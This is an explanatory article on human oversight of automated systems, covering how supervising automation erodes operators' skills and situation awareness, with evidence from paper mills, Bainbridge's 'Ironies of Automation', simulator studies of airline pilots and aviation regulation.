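# Human oversight of automated decisions when people supervise work they no longer do

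## How automation turns doing the work into supervising it

In human oversight of automated decisions, a machine works out a decision, and often carries it out, while a person remains responsible for it. The person can usually stop the machine, correct it or withhold approval. Pilots oversee autopilots in this way, as control-room operators do refineries, doctors do software that marks up scans, and officials do the computers that calculate what a welfare claimant owes. In many of these jobs, the overseer used to do the task by hand or took over from people who did. Researchers have worried since the early decades of computer control that watching a task is a different job from doing it, and that people who only watch may do so badly and lose their skill at the task itself.

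Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, saw pulp and paper mill operators go from doing the work to supervising it in the 1980s. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) drew on five years of fieldwork at eight organisations, according to Publishers Weekly. Operators who could once judge pulp by touch or smell sat in a control room after the computers came. At the mill called Piney Wood, the room had carpet, upholstered swivel chairs, terminals in polished oak cabinets and lights angled to keep glare off the screens.

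The operators were unhappy there, at least at first. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones collects passages from the book in which workers feel they can no longer see or touch their work and operators do not trust the data. One worker found the job both easier and more complicated, because you had to know what a number meant before you could trust it. An engineer in *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a critical review of the book, explained that you see a dash on the screen and have to picture a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. Some operators made do with closed-circuit television of the floors they used to walk.

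Zuboff called the skill these people had before "action-centred". They had learned it by watching and imitating, and few of them could have written it down. Managers spoke of the "art" of running the plant. Working in the control room required what she called "intellective" skill, the ability to reason explicitly from symbols about what was happening in a process somewhere else and how one's own keystrokes had affected it.

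In *Memories of a Dying Industry*, Krebs (2017) documents the older kind of skill by observing and interviewing papermakers at Frogmore, an English mill that kept a machine from about 1895 running until 2009. The papermakers reached between hot drying cylinders to feel how damp the paper was, and listened to the vacuum, which got louder when the pulp got wetter. One of them, Jim Patterson, read on night shifts while he felt the reel for thin spots and adjusted the air feeds. A foreman once caught him doing the whole job without looking up from his book. Test instruments existed, but by the time a result came back, the machine had produced 10 to 15 tons of bad paper. The men estimated that a newcomer needed seven to ten years to learn to judge paper this way.

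Nearly all of this evidence is testimony, some of it from people whose standing depended on the old skill. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information-systems journals that cite Zuboff's book, classed 153 of the citations as cursory, and found it remarkable that nobody had tested the theory. The testimony is good evidence of what the change was like for people in the mills, but it doesn't measure how much better or worse anyone controlled the pulp afterwards.

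### Abstraction and the supervisory role

The mill operators' work became more abstract at the same time as they moved into a supervisory role. Abstraction means working from a simplified description, such as a drawing or a programming language, that hides the detail beneath it. In a supervisory role, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it, approves its results and intervenes, but does not do the task directly.

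*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981), a working paper that preceded the book, gives fairly clear examples of work becoming abstract and work becoming supervisory. Nellie Weymouth operated a linotype machine, which casts lines of metal type, until her newspaper gave her a computer terminal. She still sets the text, but she can no longer touch the type. Thomas Lindstrom is an airline pilot who monitors computer controls that make the flight decisions. On a good flight he shouldn't have to do anything, and he resents having to babysit a panel. In the mills, the two changes happened together. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a mill worker's complaint from the book that it was like driving with "your lights out" (the abstraction) and "someone else pushing the accelerator" (the supervision).

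The difference matters because a person who works through an abstraction still makes the decisions, practises making them every day and finds out how they turned out, while a supervisor may do none of these things.

Supervision comes in degrees. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army on air defence, reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. On the lowest step, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one action, carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, or gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. On the highest step, it acts and ignores the operator. Moving from approval to veto reverses the default, so the computer now acts if the operator is slow, confused or looking elsewhere. In both Gulf wars, crews ran the Patriot missile system in a fully automatic mode against ballistic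 missiles, with operators monitoring. The system hit its targets but also misclassified tracks, which led, particularly in the 2003 war, to what Hawley and colleagues call an unacceptable number of engagements against friendly forces.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of how supervising automation affects a person. It begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong. Bainbridge then asks what a person would need to do this.

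Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine sense of how much to adjust and when, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. Worse, this person will have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Later research on airline pilots has complicated this part of her argument, but she was writing mainly about process plants, and she knew of one where the operators switched the process to manual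 unless managers were present on the night shift.

Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge as well as manual skill. An operator facing a situation that nobody has met before has to devise a strategy, which is only possible with a good understanding of how the process behaves. Bainbridge held that people develop this understanding only by using it and finding out whether it was right. If they are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises, they will probably not understand or remember much of it. Even people who have the knowledge find it harder to recall if they seldom use it, as with a school subject they never thought about again after passing the exam.

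She pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators. The automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A plant could therefore run well for decades on experience that no one was replacing, and no one could tell this from its safety record. Two years earlier, a bank manager had made a similar point to Zuboff. He said his people had become more technical and sophisticated but understood banking less well, because newcomers had never seen the manual procedures.

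Strictly, deskilling means losing a skill through disuse, but the newcomers at the bank had never acquired the skill. The two conditions look alike from outside, and people often call both deskilling. An expert who is out of practice can brush up, but a novice has to learn from scratch, possibly after the last person who could teach the skill has retired.

Even an operator who has kept both the skill and the knowledge still needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they took over, to get a feel for the process. After that, they had in their heads a set of conclusions about what the process would probably do and what they meant to do about it, more than a list of readings. A supervisor who responds to an alarm has none of this. They can act at once on very little information or, if the state of the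 plant allows, take time to check and think.

This supervisor lacks what is usually called situation awareness, which means knowing what state the system is in and what it is likely to do next. Hawley and colleagues take their definition from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will change.

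Bainbridge argued that supervisors can't just keep watching. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log is a classic remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller also hides the early signs of trouble, because it keeps correcting for a fault and the readings look normal until the controller can no longer correct for it. The half-hour figure applies to watching a dull display for rare signals. It shouldn't be applied to someone who reads and approves dozens of results an hour, whose problem may be quite different.

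The last and most damaging step of the argument is about checking. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator, considers more factors and applies more exact criteria, yet the company now asks the operator to make sure the computer is deciding correctly. The operator can't redo the computer's work in real time and can at most judge from a distance whether a decision looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is hard to see why anyone should trust human judgement about which ones look acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task".

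People checking a computer's output sometimes have more to go on than that output and their own reasoning. They have an independent check, meaning evidence about a result that does not come from the system that produced it. In Zuboff's 1981 paper, Linda Winthrop, a data analyst at a bank, distrusts the computer and redoes most calculations by hand from her own parallel records. Staff at a branch of another bank kept writing paper tickets after the computer had made them unnecessary, against the wishes of top management, because they wanted something they could put their hands on. None of these people calculated better than the machine, but they had a second source, and disagreement between two sources is informative even when neither is especially good.

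Winthrop's habit made her reports take almost twice as long as they should have, and efficiency reviews remove habits like hers first. According to Zuboff, where nobody has such habits, it becomes difficult to challenge information without understanding how the system generated it, and the system's designers end up with an authority that no one can dispute.

Bainbridge reasoned from experience of industrial plants and a modest number of studies, without reporting an experiment of her own, and some steps in her argument are better supported than others. The argument holds together because the failures it describes reinforce each other. Someone who has lost their feel for the process will be worse at both spotting and fixing problems, and the better the automation works, the fewer chances there are to discover this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need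 a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

### Four faults that look like one

When a supervisor misses something, people usually blame complacency, or rubber-stamping in office work. These terms conflate four separate failures. The supervisor may not have been watching, or may have been watching without knowing what state the system was in. They may have had good reason to doubt the machine and deferred to it anyway. Or they may have lacked the skill to recognise the problem or do anything about it.

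A rough way to tell these problems apart is to ask what would have prevented the error. If a louder alarm would have been enough, the supervisor wasn't paying attention. If they needed ten quiet minutes with the readings, they had lost track of the system's state. If they would have got it right without seeing the machine's answer, they deferred to it. If none of these would have helped, they lacked the skill.

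Patterson told Krebs about a crew that was starting up a newly built paper machine after training only on a computer. One night they saw on the control screen that a thin spot was developing. Patterson said anyone with a couple of years on a paper machine would have recognised a wire ridge. The crew followed the manual and stayed in the control room until an experienced papermaker arrived with the day shift, shut the plant down and changed the fabric. They had never learned what the pattern meant. This was a lack of skill rather than complacency, since they were watching the right reading and nothing suggests that they suppressed a better opinion of their own. It is one man's story about somebody else's crew, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates the skill fault clearly. Krebs compares the crew with Steve Fuller, who had learned the trade in older British mills and took happily to a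 heavily instrumented newsprint machine in South Africa in 1985. Fuller had seen the machine being built, and he still had his old feel for paper.

Deference to a machine is called automation bias, which means following the machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Zuboff's interviews contain both forms. One worker reasoned that if he did what the computer told him, the responsibility lay with the computer. Others, according to The Christian Science Monitor, had come to rely on the system so completely that they could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens. These workers may also have been losing their skills, a separate fault that can occur alongside automation bias. Automation does not always lead to deference, though, as the same study found many operators who did not believe the screen at all.

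In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) regard automatic endorsement of the AI's output as the main way that teams of people and AI systems fail. They also warn that the largest synthesis of experiments on such teams mostly covers systems older and simpler than today's language models, and that results vary enormously between experiments.

Not knowing the current state is harder to isolate as a fault, because in real accidents it usually comes with rusty skills. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris separated the two in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. There were five levels of help: none, advice only, a system that acted once the person agreed,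 a system that acted unless the person vetoed it, and full automation. After a while the expert system failed and everyone had to decide alone.

After the failure, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had been deciding by hand all along. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Full automation also partly reduced situation awareness, as people could still report the basic facts of the situation but understood less well what those facts meant. Inattention can't have been the main cause, since they had taken in the data, and a laboratory session is too short for a skill to decay. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching a process instead of controlling it intervene more slowly and less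 well. The experiment used one artificial task, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a refinery, and the harm here was delay, which matters a great deal in some jobs and hardly at all in others.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, analyses 18 experiments. It ranks the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes on later stages between gathering information and carrying out an action, and as it does more of the work at each stage. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced people's workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been working with more of it did worse, and their situation awareness was lower. The harm was most likely to appear once the machine moved from analysing information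 to selecting the action.

Because Onnasch and colleagues summarised the experiments by statistical significance, their result is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The experiments were also too short to show much about what years of disuse would do. The harm sets in when the machine goes from analysing information to selecting the action, which is when the person becomes a supervisor. A person given a machine's analysis works from something more abstract but still makes the choice. An organisation that judges the change by ordinary days will see only the improvement, because the harm appears when the machine fails.

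### Whether the job needs less skill or more

All of this would matter less if the supervisor's job needed less skill than the old one, but writers have long disagreed about whether it does. Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who had worked as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers use machinery to take both skill and control over the work away from workers. *In the Age of the Smart Machine* contrasts him with James Bright, who studied automation earlier and whose findings Braverman reused for the opposite purpose. Bright was pleased that machines had made work less physically demanding, while Braverman thought that equipment that employers owned was taking over workers' skills, and that workers would become less capable as they had fewer chances to develop skill.

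The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the tasks that need less expertise, fewer people qualify for the job that remains, and wages rise. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and wages fall. Autor and Thompson estimated the expertise each task required from the wording of occupational descriptions, and found this pattern over four decades. Accounting clerks lost routine work and became fewer and better paid, whereas inventory clerks lost expert work and became more numerous and worse paid. This evidence suggests that the deskilling Braverman described is real but is only one of the effects of automation.

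Zuboff would probably have agreed that the outcome was open, but she thought the choice lay with managers. She thought a computer system automates work and also turns it into information workers can learn from. Some of the people she met ended up with more interesting jobs and a better understanding of what their company was doing. But managers who feared for their authority tended to keep the information to themselves.

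Bainbridge had already seen a problem with the economists' good news. She wrote that by taking away the easy parts of a task, automation can make the difficult parts more difficult. People used to practise on the easy parts, so a job can demand more expertise than before while giving its holder fewer chances to acquire it. Wages across an occupation are a reasonable guide to what the work demands, but they don't show whether a particular operator could take over when needed. They can even mislead. Bainbridge observed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last remaining symbol of a status that the work no longer justified.

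Evidence from older tools is more encouraging. Margondai and colleagues point to two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. They treat the question for generative AI as unsettled, since earlier tools took over storage and arithmetic while the new ones compose the answer. The calculator is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it abstracts away the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate and how to use the result. Having students check off a machine's finished solutions would be a different experiment.

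### When approval amounts to a judgement

A person with any of the four faults can still sign or click, so the cases that follow need a stricter test than whether a human was present. The working standard is meaningful judgement, which means that the supervisor can form an independent view of whether a result is right and can change it in time.

Supervisors can form an independent view without doing the work again. They can rely on their own skill, like Patterson's hand on the reel, or on an independent check, like Winthrop's parallel records. The view is not independent if it rests entirely on the output of the system being supervised. To change the result in time, supervisors need enough time before it takes effect and the authority to act on a doubt. They may have an independent view or the ability to change the result, but not both. The start-up crew at the paper machine had hours to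 act but could not see what was wrong. An official may see that a figure is absurd but be unable to correct it because the letter has already gone out. Winthrop meets both conditions, but this nearly doubles the working time.

The standard is about verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. The kind must be specified because someone who reliably catches arithmetic slips may miss a wrong assumption about where the numbers came from. The direct way to measure this capacity is to switch the checker off, plant errors of that kind among ordinary results, and count how many of them people find. A record of approvals can't establish it, and neither can asking supervisors how confident they feel.

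## What automation did to airline pilots' skills

Researchers have repeatedly tested airline pilots in simulators with the automation switched off to measure what they could still do. Other supervisors are almost never tested this way. Pilots are closer to a best case for human oversight than a typical one, because they learn to fly by hand before they supervise anything, return to the simulator for regular checks, and work beside another pilot.

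### What the machines took over

Airlines automated flying one part at a time, and each part took a different skill out of daily use. The autopilot holds a heading and altitude that the pilot has set. The autothrottle controls engine power, and therefore speed. According to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, pilots had to enter each command into early autopilots during the flight. They still had to know where the aircraft was and decide what it should do next.

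The flight director changed pilots' work more subtly. It calculates the control movements the route requires and displays them as commands that either the autopilot or a pilot can follow. A pilot flying by hand can keep the aircraft lined up with the commands without having to scan the separate instruments for speed, altitude and heading and work out a correction. Pilots call flying without a flight director "raw data" flying.

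Navigation used to keep crews busy. They tuned a radio beacon, flew to it, noticed when they had arrived, and set up the equipment for the next leg. With a flight management computer, they enter the whole route before departure, including courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distance, time and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, and switches to the next leg automatically. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) dates the first "glass" cockpits, which have screens instead of dials, to the late 1970s. By the late 1980s, airliners also had flight management systems and fly-by-wire, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

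Machines also took over fault detection, which eliminated the flight engineer's job. A cockpit crew in the 1950s consisted of a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a Bosnian article on one-pilot airliners. The flight engineer monitored the engines and the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. In a modern cockpit, an alerting system monitors the equipment, announces failures and recommends how to respond to many of them. Early Boeing 747s carried a flight engineer, but the 747-400, which entered service in 1989, needs only two pilots. They are responsible for the systems the flight engineer used to monitor, though a machine now does most of the monitoring.

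### The safety record

Airliners crash far less often per flight than they did when five people flew them. The DOT Office of Inspector General credits automation with a significant part in this. Engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training all improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how large a part, but there is little serious doubt that automation made flying safer. An autopilot can hold an altitude for nine hours, a task that would tire a pilot, and it frees the crew to think about weather and fuel. An assessment of the skills pilots have lost should also take into account the crashes that automation has prevented.

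Several recent accidents have involved poor supervision by pilots. When Asiana Airlines Flight 214 landed short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, US investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation, let the airspeed drop because they monitored it poorly, and failed to abort the landing properly. A month later, both pilots of a UPS cargo flight failed to monitor their altitude on the final approach to Birmingham, Alabama, and crashed.

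The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents it reviewed in 1994. It had picked accidents in which the crew played a part, so the review doesn't show how often poor monitoring causes airline accidents in general. Accidents are also poor evidence of whether pilots have lost a skill, because nobody tested the crews beforehand.

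### Sixteen pilots with the automation off

A 2014 NASA study, cited as evidence by the DOT Office of Inspector General, is the most detailed test of which skills pilots have kept. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines volunteered for about five hours in a simulator. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged 17,844 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. They flew into Memphis, which most of them did not know. A pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and did whatever the participant asked, but gave no advice, even if he saw something going wrong.

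The researchers separated hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) from cognitive skills, which include keeping track of where the aircraft is, working out what comes next, and recognising that an instrument has failed.

A 1971 experiment had already given some reason to expect hand-eye and cognitive skills to fade differently. Pilots trained to proficiency in instrument flying, then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their cognitive skill. Airline pilots, however, keep flying, and their procedures require them to check the computer's descent point with a rough calculation of their own and compare each new course with the chart. This might be enough practice to maintain their cognitive skills.

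Pilots' hand-eye skills held up well. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, compared with 5 of 48 both when they flew by hand with the flight director and when they flew on raw data. The researchers found no significant effect of the automation on performance in this phase. On the raw-data approach, one pilot lost the line of the runway and two lost the descent path, but they noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

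When flying by hand, pilots had the most trouble with the missed approach, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away quickly. They were more than ten knots off the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. This is decent flying for people who were out of practice. Eleven of the sixteen said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever turned both off to maintain their skills.

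The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer. Only one of the sixteen got through the arrival, approach and missed approach without making any of the errors the researchers recorded. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they still remembered how the equipment worked. But they lost track of the flight's progress. Four read an altitude on their chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

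Seven of the sixteen pilots misplaced the missed approach point, where a crew that can't see the runway must abandon the landing. Four of them had not set the final approach course printed on the chart and flew at least two nautical miles east of the point. The other three announced reaching it at least three miles too early or too late. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading when they climbed away. All sixteen had trained thoroughly with beacons but had not kept in practice.

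For the last part, the researchers turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three failures. This almost directly measured the pilots' ability to verify what their instruments showed.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | What followed | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 of 16 |
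| Heading indicator is off | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 of 16 |
| All airspeed readings are false | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 reached the stall warning | 15 of 16 |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures, which would look excellent in the many monitoring tests that count only what people notice. Their responses were much less reliable. All five pilots who didn't look at another altimeter left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who did look. Many of these pilots knew only that something was wrong, which is not enough for meaningful judgement.

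A blockage in the sensors that feed every airspeed indicator caused the false readings, so no indicator in the cockpit was correct. Fifteen pilots followed the false figure until the stick shaker went off, which rattles the control column when the wing is about to stall and stop producing enough lift. Fourteen pilots then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of them set off the stick shaker no more than twice, and the other half did so between 4 and 13 times. False airspeed readings also began the sequence of events that led to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in the Atlantic in 2009.

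Seven pilots said their airline at least sometimes trained them on puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. The researchers suspected that airlines practise a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites another NASA study, from 2013, which similarly found that what pilots learn from scripted emergencies may not carry over to unexpected ones.

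### Wandering thoughts

Some pilots had kept their cognitive skills much better than others, and the researchers thought this was because they paid more attention to the flight. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something unrelated. Pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, compared with 5% when it wasn't.

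Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the differences between pilots in these errors. The correlation between mind-wandering and the number of stall warnings was 0.76. There was no similar correlation for hand-flying.

According to the researchers, the computer gives pilots spare time. Those who spend it following the flight keep rehearsing the navigation in their heads, while those who think about something else stop practising. If they are right, supervisors could keep the skill by supervising properly. The explanation fits Bainbridge's view that people keep knowledge by using it.

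The evidence that wandering thoughts erode pilots' skills is thin. The researchers measured wandering thoughts in one session, not over the years in which a skill might fade. A pilot who daydreams in the simulator may make navigation errors because of inattention that day rather than lost skill. The stall warnings support the researchers' account a little, since a pilot whose control column is shaking is presumably paying attention. But with sixteen people, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Even if the account is right, people may not be able to choose to stay engaged. The researchers doubted whether anyone can keep their mind on a system that seldom fails.

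A more basic limit is that the study had no control group. Nobody tested the sixteen pilots when they were fresh from training, and no pilots who still navigated by beacon flew the same routes. The sixteen pilots' earlier skill is inferred from their own accounts of their training. They may also have been better than average, because Haslbeck and colleagues argue that fairly skilled pilots tend to volunteer for such experiments. If so, ordinary crews would do worse. A single session also cannot show how fast a skill fades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cites the study in its safety material for the claim that cognitive skills "erode quickly" without practice, but the researchers did not measure the speed of decline.

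### Hand-flying and recent practice

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested hand-eye skill by having 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand on raw instrument data. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision significantly better than time since flight school, total flying hours, or hours on the aircraft type.

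An earlier experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the gap. Fifty-seven pilots flew into Munich at the end of a simulated night flight, and the researchers disabled the autopilot and flight director. The pilots then had to follow the instrument landing system by hand, using radio beams that mark the line of the runway and the correct path of descent.

Twenty-seven of the pilots were long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The other thirty were short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but seven of them strayed further from the beams than licensing standards allow, compared with two of the first officers.

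The groups differed in more than practice. The captains were on average twenty years older and flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times heavier than the first officers' A320. The researchers deliberately chose such different groups to make any effect of practice as large as possible. *Flying the Needles* partly addresses this problem by separating rank from fleet, and it found that fleet was the strongest predictor. But long-haul crews generally fly larger aircraft and their schedules differ in other ways, so comparing fleets does not fully isolate the effect of practice. Both experiments also come from the same line of work and use similar methods, so they count for less than two independent results.

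This conflicts less with the NASA findings than it seems to, because the two studies used different limits. The NASA researchers counted a pilot as off the beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale. The licensing standard, used in the other study, allows a deviation of one dot, well short of the end. A pilot whose needle drifted between those two points would have passed in the NASA study but failed in the other.

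NASA also had no better-practised group to compare its pilots with. The 747-400 is a long-haul aircraft, so its sixteen pilots may well have flown less precisely than short-haul pilots would have. The NASA researchers called them rusty. Taken together, the two results probably mean that hand-flying becomes noticeably less precise without recent practice but usually stays good enough to land the aircraft.

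The DOT Office of Inspector General describes another test, a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which thirty experienced US airline pilots flew on basic instruments. They averaged between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre, on a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. They did best on take-offs and worst on holding patterns, which require a pilot to keep track of position and time while steering. Yet 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Pilots seem to be poor judges of their own instrument flying, so an airline can't assess it by asking them.

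It is harder to say whether cognitive skills are more fragile. Most of the NASA pilots practised flying with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but none practised navigating by beacon. They may have navigated badly because navigation is the kind of skill that fades, or because they had practised it less. The 1971 experiment is better evidence because its pilots stopped practising everything at once.

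Some of this loss hardly matters. Few airline crews will ever have to find a runway using only radio beacons, so pilots could safely forget how to tune one. But an aircraft will fly a wrong route entry as smoothly as a right one, and a pilot spots the error by knowing where the aircraft should be. A pilot who can't keep track of the flight without the computer can't independently check whether the computer is right.

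### What regulators did about it

US regulators have long required airline pilots to have recent practice. A pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days, either in flight or in a simulator. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand. The long-haul captains that Haslbeck and colleagues tested made 3.4 landings a month, more than three times the number this rule would have required, but a quarter of them still flew outside the licensing limits.

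In 2013 the FAA issued an alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. Data from normal flights and accidents had shown an increase in manual handling errors, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. The FAA worried that pilots who used automation continuously would be slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state.

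The NBAA (2013), a business aviation association, told its members that the alert recommends hand-flying when the workload is low, such as when cruising below 29,000 feet. Above that altitude, aircraft fly closer together vertically and airlines have to use the autopilot.

Airlines did not have to follow this advice, and it was aimed at hand-flying, the skill less likely to fade. A pilot who hand-flies in calm cruise practises steering, but the computer still navigates and the map stays on the screen. The NASA researchers thought that following a flight director's commands by hand was probably not enough to keep even instrument scanning sharp.

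The DOT Office of Inspector General later checked whether pilots were flying by hand more often, and found that the FAA had no way of knowing. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it told pilots to use the highest level of automation and hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, which senior managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in.

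Training and checking were not much better. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots should fly by hand, and only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors they did not know how to assess monitoring, beyond listening to what pilots call out to each other. One pilot who did evaluations for the FAA said that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes that would count against them. A regulator that relied on these checks would therefore learn very little about how well pilots flew by hand.

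The FAA replied that it had already acted. A rule it published in 2013 required more manual flying in simulator training, including arrivals, departures, recovery from stalls, and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Airlines did not have to comply until 2019, according to the auditors, though the FAA gave a date of November 2018. The agency agreed to define what monitoring involves but refused to base training on measurements of it. The auditors said the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough, and they left both of their recommendations open.

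Later guidance is more demanding, but airlines still don't have to follow it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without the force of law, makes each pilot responsible for being fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand and recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for hand-flying on ordinary flights. The recommendations in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised in June, aren't mandatory either. Airlines have reason to be reluctant, because hand-flying with passengers aboard is somewhat less precise than using the autopilot, and a pilot may never need the skill it builds. Pilots can do much of this practice more safely in a simulator, without losing precision on a passenger flight.

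### What the second pilot adds

Manufacturers would like to extend automation so that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other slept, in shifts of up to two and a half hours. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess whether this could be as safe as the present arrangement. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody can currently show that it is. *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert) reports that EASA reached the same conclusion about one-pilot crews in general, given today's cockpit design.

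The researchers found that flying with a lone pilot has not been proven safe. That is enough for a regulator to withhold permission, but it is not evidence that lone pilots crash. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they plan to install, so the researchers couldn't judge whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. At least one of the simulator experiments was also small.

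Rutten and colleagues regard cross-checking between pilots as a cornerstone of flying with a crew. In their experiment, one lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to during a simulated medical emergency in the cabin. The error went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. This was a single case, but almost all the participants said they were worried about having nobody to check them. The researchers thought a computer might be able to cross-check some predictable tasks, but certainly not all tasks and decisions with current technology. A lone pilot would have to check their own work, and people are poor at noticing mistakes they have just made.

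The second pilot also notices when the first one stops functioning. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, with an average of 90 seconds, to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The European researchers found no single instrument that could measure every kind of impairment. Ordinary tiredness may be a bigger worry than sudden illness. In one of their experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A colleague asleep nearby can't take over at once, because people may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking.

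Crews dealt with an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest period as in normal operations, which seems to favour the manufacturers. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so two people handled it. Crews also said they found it hard to start working as a team again.

A colleague is good protection against slips, because two people are unlikely to forget the same course setting at the same moment. In the NASA study, the researchers had told the co-pilot to keep quiet, and a normal co-pilot would probably have caught some of the errors. The results therefore measure one person's skill and don't predict how a crew would perform.

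A second pilot helps less when both pilots have the same problem. They may have trained at the same airline and let the same skills decline, and on the UPS flight both failed to monitor the altitude. If one pilot's altimeter lags, the other's can provide an independent check, but when the airspeed sensors are blocked, both pilots see false readings and the second can only help reason about them.

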